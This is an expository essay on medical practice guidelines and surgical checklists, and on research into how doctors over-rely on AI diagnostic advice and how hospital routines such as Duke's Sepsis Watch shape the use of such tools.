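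Under a 1990 law, specialists in Maine chose 19 guidelines in anaesthesia, emergency medicine, radiology, and obstetrics and gynaecology, and the state licensing board adopted them as regulations. From 1992 a participating doctor who was sued could plead that she had followed one of them. The patient could not use the guideline against the doctor unless the doctor raised it first. Legislators hoped to reduce defensive medicine, the tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Emergency doctors, for example, routinely X-rayed the necks of crash victims who were conscious, had no neck pain and showed no sign of nerve damage, although such patients almost never have a fracture. One of the guidelines set out when the X-ray was needed.

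At least 90% of eligible doctors in each of the four specialties accepted the offer, according to *Maine shields physicians from malpractice charges*. But in eight years no doctor used the defence in court, and the state let the project lapse. The guidelines covered perhaps 1% or 2% of medical practice, so few lawsuits could have involved them. Defence lawyers, who along with insurers decided how to argue a case, also feared that a jury would be less sympathetic to a doctor who followed guidelines than to one who used her own judgement. It is unknown whether the project changed what doctors did. GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) could not determine this, partly because the main insurer kept its claims in six incompatible computer systems.

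Elsewhere, courts have used guidelines both for and against medical defendants. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2025) discusses *Arpin v. United States*, a federal case in which the trial judge ruled that a doctor supervising a trainee must personally examine every patient the trainee has seen. The appeal court rejected that ruling because it rested on one expert's word, while Medicare's payment rules, which the court treated as evidence of what competent doctors do, excused supervisors from routinely examining those patients. The defendant still lost on other grounds. In *Yi*, a New York disciplinary case, the court relied on guidelines in ruling against physicians, even though the guidelines did not claim to set an authoritative standard. In *Adams*, the court refused to let guidelines protect a laboratory because it thought the professional bodies behind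 them had written them to help their own members in lawsuits.

A jury may also side with custom against the guidelines. Daniel Merenstein described his own trial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2004. As a trainee in Virginia, he had followed national guidelines by discussing the pros and cons of a prostate cancer blood test with a patient, and had not ordered it. The patient later turned out to have incurable prostate cancer. Other doctors testified that they simply ordered the test for men of the patient's age. The jury cleared Merenstein but found his training programme liable for $1 million.

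In 2024, members of the American Law Institute approved its first Restatement of malpractice law. The institute is a private body whose summaries of US law influence judges but do not bind them. Under the Restatement, a doctor who followed a relevant and authoritative guideline can use that as sufficient evidence that she met the standard of care, though the patient may rebut it. A patient who shows only that the doctor departed from a guideline has not proved negligence and still needs an expert.

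Hall uses breast screening to defend this difference. A national task force recommends a mammogram every two years for women at ordinary risk, while the American Cancer Society recommends one every year. If both are acceptable, a doctor who follows the task force has practised competently, and departing from the society's advice does not show that she was incompetent. Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, two lawyers who represent patients, object that many guidelines are unreliable or self-interested and that the rule favours doctors. Hall answers that the expert witnesses lawyers pick for trials have the same faults.

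Hall's logic is sound where several guidelines conflict, but it still gives doctors a reason to comply, because following an authoritative guideline brings some legal protection that departing from it does not. *Defensive medicine through the lens of the managerial perspective* cites studies in which doctors followed guidelines to protect themselves, sometimes at their patients' expense. So guidelines may not end defensive medicine, because some doctors will practise it by following them.

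### Who gains when doctors write the rules

The sociologists Stefan Timmermans and Marc Berg argued in *The Gold Standard* (2003) that individual doctors give up some autonomy to guidelines, but the profession as a whole keeps its jurisdiction. The people who choose the evidence, write the standards and adapt them to local conditions have mostly been doctors. When insurers and governments ask why treatment varies so much from one doctor to the next, a profession with its own guidelines can answer that its work rests on science, and outsiders have less reason to write the rules for it. Timmermans and Berg also found that protocols work only because staff keep adjusting them to the case at hand, so following one still takes skill.

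In most negligence cases, a jury may decide that a whole industry has been careless. For professionals, however, the new Restatement directs courts to accept what the profession agrees is competent. A society that writes a respected guideline therefore also helps set the legal standard for its members.

The historian Theodore Porter explained the spread of such rules differently in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), arguing that experts adopt strict numerical rules when powerful outsiders distrust them. His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and harbours. Rival agencies, private companies and members of Congress attacked its projects, and the corps defended itself with ever more detailed rules for calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers, an elite with secure standing, also made calculations but kept much more discretion. British actuaries, questioned by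 a parliamentary committee in 1853, insisted that no formula could replace their judgement of whether an insurance company was sound. In Porter's account, numerical rules prevail because an official can defend a decision made by a public rule without asking anyone to trust him.

Timmermans and Berg better describe the first half of the sepsis story, in which specialists wrote the bundle and promoted it through their own societies. Porter better describes the second half, in which Medicare, unable to judge doctors' decisions at the bedside, adopted the parts that a clerk could check on a chart. Six professional bodies then could not get the measure withdrawn. A profession gains from writing a standard only while it also controls how others use it. Neither account explains why there were doctors and patient groups on both sides. Weisz and colleagues are more convincing on this point because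 they trace guidelines to many groups with different aims, rather than to cost-cutters or self-protective doctors alone.

### Three studies of checklists

A checklist is shorter than a guideline, and staff use it during the work itself. It can also let a nurse enforce the rules. Peter Pronovost and colleagues tested a checklist in Michigan's intensive-care units to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins (*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, 2006). Doctors had to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, avoid the groin where possible and remove lines that were no longer needed. A nurse or other colleague watched with the checklist and could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency.

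In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues studied a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm details such as the patient's identity, allergies and the sponge count.

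Ontario soon made its hospitals report publicly whether they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

| Study | Size | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2006 | 103 intensive-care units | Mean infections per 1,000 days of catheter use | 7.7 | 1.4 (after 16 to 18 months) |
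| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| | | Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, 2014 | 101 hospitals; 109,341 procedures before, 106,370 after | Deaths (adjusted) | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| | | Complications (adjusted) | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The declines in Michigan and the eight hospitals were statistically significant, but those in Ontario were not. Ontario's odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. This interval is consistent with a modest benefit, perhaps a worthwhile one across a whole province, but not with anything close to the halving of deaths in the earlier study.

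### Why the results differed

One reason may be that the earlier studies overstated the effect. All three compared results before and after, without a comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual, so any other improvement made at the same time would look like a benefit of the checklist. In *Matching Michigan* (2013), Julian Bion and colleagues reported on England's attempt to repeat the Michigan project. Infections in adult intensive-care units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 days of catheter use, but they were already declining for other reasons, and the decline did not speed up after staff received the training.

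The surgeon Lucian Leape, a leading figure in patient safety, blamed the way Ontario introduced the checklist, arguing that it had probably failed because many teams did not really use it. He made this case in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with Urbach's study. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but they were reporting on themselves, and a ticked form does not prove that the team talked through the checks. Shauna Levy and colleagues had watched 142 operations on children at a Texas hospital for *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012). The records showed full compliance, but the observers saw staff skip most of the checks due before the first cut.

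Stronger evidence that a surgical checklist can work came from two Norwegian hospitals, where Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical specialties began using it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. This design separates the checklist's effect from general improvement over time much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, so it is hard to argue that the checklist does nothing. Ontario's result is therefore better evidence of what happens when a government orders every hospital to adopt a checklist quickly than of whether checklists can work.

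Some people who worked on or studied the Michigan project thought the checklist had received too much credit there too. Charles Bosk, Mary Dixon-Woods, Christine Goeschel and Pronovost himself argued in *Reality Check for Checklists* (2009) that a list cannot by itself change how people in a hospital treat one another. The Michigan units also had a cart that kept the supplies together, a senior leader on each team and regular reports of their own infection rates. The nurse's permission to stop a doctor may have mattered most. A nurse who saw a doctor skip a step could point to a rule that the hospital's management had promised to back, instead of having to challenge someone of higher rank on her own opinion alone.

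The surgical checklist can work the same way. The World Health Organization's instructions put one person in charge, often a nurse, who should hold up the operation until the team has dealt with each item, and they warn that this may irritate colleagues. A nurse who cannot safely irritate the surgeon will probably tick the box even when the team has not dealt with the item. This may explain why the same checklist worked in some places and not in others, although none of these studies compared hospitals that gave nurses the power to stop an operation with hospitals that did not.

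### What separates a guideline from AI

A doctor who distrusts a guideline can find out who wrote it, read the trials it cites and argue with the authors in public. The critics of the sepsis bundle did all of this. They could check the Detroit result in new trials because Rivers had published his protocol, and propose specific changes to SEP-1 because Medicare had published every step. A radiologist who distrusts a flag on a head scan can usually check much less. The vendor may not disclose the data behind the product, no named specialists vouch for the individual flag, and the next software update may change the output. Tools built on language models can cite papers and give reasons, but those reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

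Guidelines also tend to state their exceptions. The Maine rule on neck X-rays applied to conscious patients without pain or nerve damage, so doctors knew it did not cover a confused patient. An AI tool may also be unreliable for some kinds of patient, but often nobody has written down which kinds, and its output looks the same for them as for everyone else.

The cookbook objection applies less to AI than to a guideline. A committee writes a guideline for a class of patients, and the doctor has to decide whether a particular patient belongs to it, a decision that Sackett and colleagues reserved for clinical expertise. A sepsis alert already draws on the patient's own blood pressure, test results and history. It may well suit her better than a fixed fluid dose of 30 millilitres per kilogram, but a doctor who wants to override it can no longer simply say that the advice was meant for other patients.

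## How individual professionals come to accept wrong advice

A doctor who sees a wrong recommendation can often still reach the right answer, because she also has the patient's history and test results. Hospitals that keep a human in the loop count on her to do so. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output.

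Experiments support the warning, but their figures differ widely, largely because the researchers counted different things. In one, inexperienced radiologists were wrong on about 80% of the cases where the advice was wrong. In another, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in only 7% of readings.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead a professional to act on wrong advice, which is an error of commission, or to overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it, which is an error of omission. A radiologist makes the first kind of error if she reports a bleed because software marked a speck of calcium, and the second if she skims past a real bleed because the software marked nothing. The product that Del Gaizo and colleagues followed in US teleradiology did not flag about a quarter of bleeds, so its users regularly had the chance to make an error of omission.

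In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some students also had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to report an event, those students missed it 41% of the time, although the gauges showed it. Students who had only the gauges missed 3%. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues reported a similar problem in breast screening in 2004. Readers who used detection software missed more of the cancers it had left unmarked than readers who worked without it.

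Errors of omission, in which a professional misses a problem the software failed to flag, are probably harder to correct than errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong suggestion. A doctor can disagree with a wrong suggestion, but an unmarked scan looks the same whether the software was right or wrong. Most recent experiments test commission, because a researcher can easily plant a wrong suggestion and count who follows it. These experiments may therefore leave out much of the harm in screening, where most scans are clear and a doctor who trusts the tool has good reason to move quickly.

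### The pull of a suggested answer

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information we receive. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues measured it in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of 28 pathology staff, nearly all qualified pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's figure on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

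Researchers often express the pull of advice as a weight. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. A pathologist who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 30% has a weight of 0.5. On a variant of this measure, the pathologists averaged 0.51. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own earlier figure and the AI's had similar weights (0.55 and 0.44).

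The average of two independent estimates is usually better than either alone, so moving halfway towards advice isn't necessarily a mistake. With no time limit, the pathologists' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with the AI's help. But poor AI estimates still pulled the pathologists' estimates towards them, though less strongly than good ones. The time limit increased the AI's influence, raising its weight in the model from 0.41 to 0.48. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the time limit, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it.

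A doctor can't settle on a midpoint between two diagnoses as she could between two numbers, so a suggested diagnosis has to influence her differently, mainly by changing what she looks for. Rosbach and colleagues describe automation bias as blind trust that often replaces a watchful search for information. Because many diseases share symptoms, a doctor who starts from a suggested disease can easily find symptoms that fit it. She may then stop looking before she reaches the finding that rules it out.

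### The cost of checking

The more accurate a tool is, the longer a doctor must spend checking its recommendations to find each error. Suppose each check takes five minutes and catches any error. She spends an average of 25 minutes for every error she finds if the tool is right 80% of the time, and 250 minutes if it is right 98% of the time. It may be sensible for her to check the more accurate tool less often. But if she rarely checks, she has little evidence of how accurate the tool is, and a short run of correct recommendations can persuade her to stop checking too soon.

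Thomas Dratsch and colleagues built such a run of success into an experiment published in 2023. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists thought the suggested grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

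| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Because every image came with a suggestion, the table does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Part of the gap between the two columns may therefore come from correct suggestions raising accuracy rather than wrong ones lowering it.

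In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether better tools make people try less. He had 181 professional recruiters judge 44 job applications each, and randomly assigned some a more accurate AI and others a less accurate one. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and more often simply accepted its choice. Their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI, so the better advice did not make up for their reduced effort.

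The more experienced recruiters drove this result. Experience had the opposite effect on the radiologists, and the pathologists with more years of practice also relied on the AI less. Perhaps experience helps people recognize that a particular answer is wrong, but only if they are still checking the answers. However, the recruiters were inferring candidates' mathematical ability from their applications, and doctors might not respond to a better tool in the same way.

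### When outcomes contradict the advice

Doctors eventually learn what happened to many of their patients, so bad results might correct misplaced trust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

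The AI's labels were false. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. Doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated how well the drug worked in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, but the doctors gave the "highly sensitive" group 69.5 and the other group 51.

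In the second experiment the drug was useless, because 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

The doctors followed the labels and so collected evidence that seemed to confirm them. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a doctor would treat about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. She would see about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. If she compared these counts without accounting for how many patients she had treated in each group, she would conclude that the AI was right. She would also have only about three untreated "highly sensitive" patients to compare with the rest.

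Some of this trust was reasonable, because nobody had given the doctors a reason to doubt the AI and 60 patients is a small sample. Even among treated patients, chance alone would make the two groups' recovery rates differ by ten points or more about half the time. The doctors' belief in a useless drug is harder to excuse, but the AI may not have caused it. In earlier experiments, people often credited a treatment that did nothing when most patients recovered anyway. The AI's clearest effect is the roughly 20-point gap between the doctors' ratings for the two groups.

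Vinas and colleagues had expected doctors who liked AI, or who thought this one reliable, to follow it more closely. In the first experiment they asked about both, and neither made a detectable difference to how often the doctors gave the drug. A hospital probably cannot identify the doctors most at risk by asking what they think of AI.

### Fluent text and the appearance of competence

A chatbot gives a doctor paragraphs with reasons and supporting findings, rather than just a label or a score. It can write just as clearly and in as much detail when it is wrong. Still, it is natural to treat clear, detailed writing about a medical case as a sign of competence, because producing it usually takes some medical knowledge.

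*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside ordinary medical references. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

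Bihorac (2026) describes one of these cases in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, that the case did not include. ALS also causes weakness and trouble swallowing, so a doctor who started from that suggestion would have found some support for it.

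Doctors offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, while those offered the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician calls the danger a "fluency trap" and reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. The averages include the doctors who didn't, as well as the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the unadjusted gap on the other three was about 23 points.

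The trial does not show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from the help that the second group did not get in three cases, rather than from damage done by the errors.

The trial also does not show that fluency was responsible, since the researchers did not compare polished advice with the same advice written badly. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the idea that fluent, assured language increases automation bias as plausible but not directly tested. The nearest evidence comes from an MIT Media Lab experiment, reported by Digital Health Insights, in which members of the public read answers to medical questions without knowing who or what had written them. They found the AI's answers more thorough and easier to understand than doctors' replies. Doctors know more medicine than these readers did, but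 a surgeon who asks a chatbot about a kidney problem may not be much better at spotting a mistake.

A chatbot can also reinforce a doctor's mistake by repeating it. Bihorac describes an analysis of 58 exchanges in which doctors and an AI each listed possible diagnoses. When the AI saw the doctor's list before answering, its answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with only 3% when it answered first. A doctor who asks for a second opinion and gets her own ideas back may become more confident without having learned anything.

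### Why one study found a rate of only 7%

The pathologists' results look far less alarming than the mammogram results. Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that earlier studies in other specialties found using the same kind of measure. This measure counts an error only if the doctor was right on her own, the AI was wrong, and she changed her answer to match the AI's.

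The pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells, and the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. They chose 25% because it is the minimum for one kind of DNA test. A pathologist who moved from 60% to 40% because of bad advice was not counted as making an error, even if the true figure was 60%. Nor did the researchers count cases in which a pathologist was wrong both before and after seeing wrong advice. This left 38 cases, which they divided by all 560 readings made with the AI, including those in which its advice was right.

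That last step accounts for much of the difference from the mammogram study, which reported accuracy only on the images with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 60 points less often on those images, but only 12 of the 40 images had wrong suggestions, so the loss across all 40 is about 18 points. For the most experienced group it is about 11 points. The gap between that 11% and the pathologists' 7% is small enough that differences in the task, the tool or the doctors could explain it. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the cut-off in a quarter of the pathologists' readings, the same 38 errors would be 27% of the readings in which an error was possible.

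The narrow measure has the advantage of excluding mistakes that doctors would have made without the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors who saw a wrong AI diagnosis during a consultation gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%). When the AI ran in the background and doctors never saw its output, they still matched its wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 cases (40%), perhaps because hard cases can mislead both doctors and software. The difference of about 16 points could have been due to chance.

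Professionals sometimes abandon a correct answer for reasons other than the AI's advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer, for a total of 1,300 readings. They corrected 384 errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. The AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis in 33 of those 46 cases, so at most 13 changes, or 1% of all readings, could have been deference to the AI. The AI was also usually right when it disagreed with the clinicians, which gave them few opportunities to accept wrong advice. The pathologists read their images two weeks apart, and some of their 38 changes may also have been ordinary inconsistency.

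The cleanest way to measure the harm from wrong advice is to compare it with no advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did this in 2023 with 457 US clinicians, who assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Bihorac reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, and that showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help.

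| Participants and task | Comparison for the wrong advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists, mammograms | Right advice | 37 to 60 points fewer correct |
| 44 doctors, written cases | Right advice | Score 11.6 points lower over six cases, three with errors |
| 457 clinicians, respiratory failure | No advice | Accuracy 11.3 points lower |
| Doctors in simulated consultations | Advice hidden from the doctor | 57% gave the AI's wrong diagnosis, against 40% |
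| 28 pathology staff, tumour images | Their own earlier reading | 7% of all readings changed from right to wrong |

### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, raised a different objection to Qazi's trial. They argued that it shows the effect of bad information from any source, and that a doctor might have gone just as wrong if a respected colleague had suggested ALS and mentioned an electromyogram. Nobody in the trial received the flawed advice from a person, so its results cannot show whether they are right.

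Researchers can test the objection by keeping the advice the same and changing only its apparent source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do as AI Say* with 138 radiologists and a group of doctors from internal and emergency medicine. The doctors looked at chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a radiologist (*Investigating physician trust in AI systems*). Human experts had written all the advice. Wrong advice made the doctors' diagnoses significantly less accurate whichever label it carried.

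A newer experiment had a similar result. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human. Vinas and colleagues had also seen the pattern from their study before, when members of the public followed false patient labels that the researchers had not attributed to an AI.

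Much of what researchers call automation bias seems to be the ordinary difficulty of ignoring bad advice. Experiments that change only the label on the advice support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu on this point. Some other figures suggest that machines do have extra influence. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, whereas general practitioners in one study moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk. But those figures are weaker evidence than the label experiments because they come from different people doing different tasks.

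The radiologists in Gaube's study rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice still lowered the doctors' accuracy. Nearly all the radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey said they did not trust their software when it contradicted their first impression, though it may influence them more than they believe.

The objection matters less to a hospital deciding whether to install a tool. Most of its doctors would otherwise have no adviser for a routine case, so the hospital needs to know how they perform with and without the tool. Changing the label also leaves out differences in the advice itself. A human consultant rarely cites a test that nobody performed, and if she did, the doctor could ask her where she saw the result.

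### From planted errors to real patients

In these experiments, a doctor who accepts bad advice harms nobody. She also cannot examine the patient again, order another test or wait a day to see what happens. Rosbach and colleagues point out that real time pressure comes from heavy caseloads, which a ten-second countdown may not reproduce. In the study by Vinas and colleagues, doctors knew nothing about each patient except the AI's label, and the researchers advise caution in applying their results to real decisions.

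Planted errors are also more common than most hospitals would tolerate in a tool that recommends diagnoses. Advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and for half of the cases given to one group in Qazi's trial. A tool that erred less often would mislead doctors less often overall. But if doctors behave like Dell'Acqua's recruiters, they would also watch it less closely and might catch a smaller share of its errors. The experiments therefore do not show whether the over-reliance rate is higher or lower in practice than in the laboratory.

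Doctors may learn to distrust tools that raise many false alarms, whereas the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram study encouraged trust. The Moscow radiologists whom Khoruzhaya and colleagues studied followed none of their software's 338 wrong outputs. That figure probably overstates how well they reject wrong advice, but the contrast with the mammogram study is too large to ignore.

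Studies of real consultations have found less sign of deference, but most could easily have missed it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. The researchers could do little better than guess which notes came from those specialists and which came from colleagues who had received no assessment. They took this as compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's output. The result does count against wholesale copying, but a doctor who accepted one bad diagnosis in 50 would still write notes that looked normal overall, and the comparison did not separately examine the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

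UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* summarises a study of 461 urgent-care visits in Los Angeles, in which the AI's recommendations matched the doctors' final decisions 56.8% of the time. This agreement rate is no more informative than the rates for head scans, because nobody knows whether the doctors had looked at the recommendations.

Outside experiments, doctors also choose when to consult an AI tool. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* followed clinicians at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Kenya, who had such a tool built into their patient records. They often skipped it when a case looked familiar and used it mainly when a case was difficult or unclear, then drew on their own knowledge and experience to decide whether to follow the advice. This saves time and avoids much needless exposure to wrong advice, but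 it also means that clinicians consult the tool most when they are least able to tell whether it is wrong. An experiment that assigns the same cases to everyone cannot measure that risk.

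## How hospital routines decide whose judgement counts

The clinicians at Penda Health could skip their AI tool when a case looked familiar. Hospital staff often have less choice, because managers decide who sees a machine's output first, where it appears, how long staff have to consider it and what they must do if they disagree. These arrangements help explain why doctors dismiss most drug interaction warnings, while a nurse in California followed a sepsis alert she was sure was wrong and drew blood from a leukaemia patient.

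### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a ten-month study of 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital, covering more than 1,000 cases. Three departments each had a different AI tool. All three tools had performed about as well as radiologists in published tests, but their results came without explanations. Radiologists in every department formed their own opinion before looking at the AI result, and the two differed in most of the cases the researchers saw.

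Chest radiologists search CT scans for nodules, small growths that may be early lung cancer. The AI circled suspected nodules, often in places the radiologist had passed over. The radiologist would then zoom in on each circle, scroll through the neighbouring slices, change the contrast and look at the patient's earlier scans. In one case, a radiologist examined three extra spots the AI had circled, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". The software could not answer questions, and the radiologists searched the scan for their own reasons to accept or reject each circle.

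The radiologists came to rely on the AI's circles. When its results failed to load one afternoon, one radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and went through the scan several more times before reluctantly writing her report without them.

Breast radiologists typically each assessed more than 100 patients a day, spending an average of less than three minutes on each case. Their AI marked areas of the mammogram that it classified as malignant, and many of the marks fell on scars or calcium deposits that the radiologists had already judged harmless. They glanced at the marks and usually dismissed them. One said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." They also would not cancel a biopsy just because the AI had left a worrying spot unmarked.

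Paediatric radiologists used AI to estimate bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is. Doctors use it to help decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. Radiologists normally compare an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The AI gave an age in years and months, and the software entered it in the draft report automatically. The radiologists did not understand how anyone could tell that a hand was 11 years and 8 months old. When they disagreed with the figure, they could only look again at the same X-ray and the same textbook, and they rarely changed their minds.

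Attitudes to AI were similar in all three departments, so they do not explain why only the chest radiologists drew on its results. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things mattered: whether radiologists thought the AI could see things they missed, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could check its output against. The chest radiologists believed that the AI found nodules they would overlook, and they could check its output against the hundreds of images in a CT scan. The breast radiologists had little time and a low opinion of their tool. The paediatric radiologists had only one X-ray per child to check the output against.

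Three departments are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. Nobody measured how accurate the tools were in daily use. Their accuracy may have differed, and the breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss their tool. The researchers also did not know what later happened to the patients, so they could not say whether the chest radiologists' extra effort led to better diagnoses.

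The AI took up time in all three departments. A radiologist asks a colleague for a second opinion only when she is in doubt, but the AI gave one on every case, including the easy ones. If managers buy such a tool to save time and then allow fewer minutes per scan, chest radiologists may start to treat the AI's circles the way the breast radiologists treated its marks.

### From a score to a phone call at Duke

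At Urbanside, the person who saw the AI's output could also accept or reject it. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina gave those tasks to different people when it introduced Sepsis Watch, which estimates each emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency doctors who worked with the system.

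The model recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis each hour from the electronic record. An app shows each patient as a coloured card, black for those who already meet the criteria for sepsis and red for those at high risk. A nurse from the hospital's rapid-response team, which normally helps with patients who suddenly get worse, watches the cards from another part of the hospital. When she sees a black or red card, she reads the patient's chart and phones the senior doctor in the emergency department. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff order and complete the treatment bundle.

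Doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that a phone call got their attention at once, while they were more likely to ignore a pop-up message. The score therefore probably had more influence when a nurse called about it than it would have had on a screen. But the nurse had to call a doctor who outranked her, and whom she often did not know, about a patient she had never seen. Doctors sometimes asked why the score was high. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Some doctors also worried about being sued if they decided not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis.

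The nurses worked out how to make the calls acceptable to doctors. They discussed several patients in one call, avoided shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk. They mentioned details from the chart to show they had done more than read out a score. If the doctor was not worried about sepsis, they did not argue. One nurse explained that the doctor knew the patient, whereas she was looking at a computer screen.

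Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the same project for the Data & Society report *Repairing Innovation*. They call what the nurses did "repair work". Sepsis Watch had disrupted the usual flow of information and relations between doctors and nurses, and the nurses had to mend both before the system could function. This took tact and emotional effort, which organisations often fail to notice or value. Another hospital could therefore buy the same model and get worse results if it had nobody to do this work.

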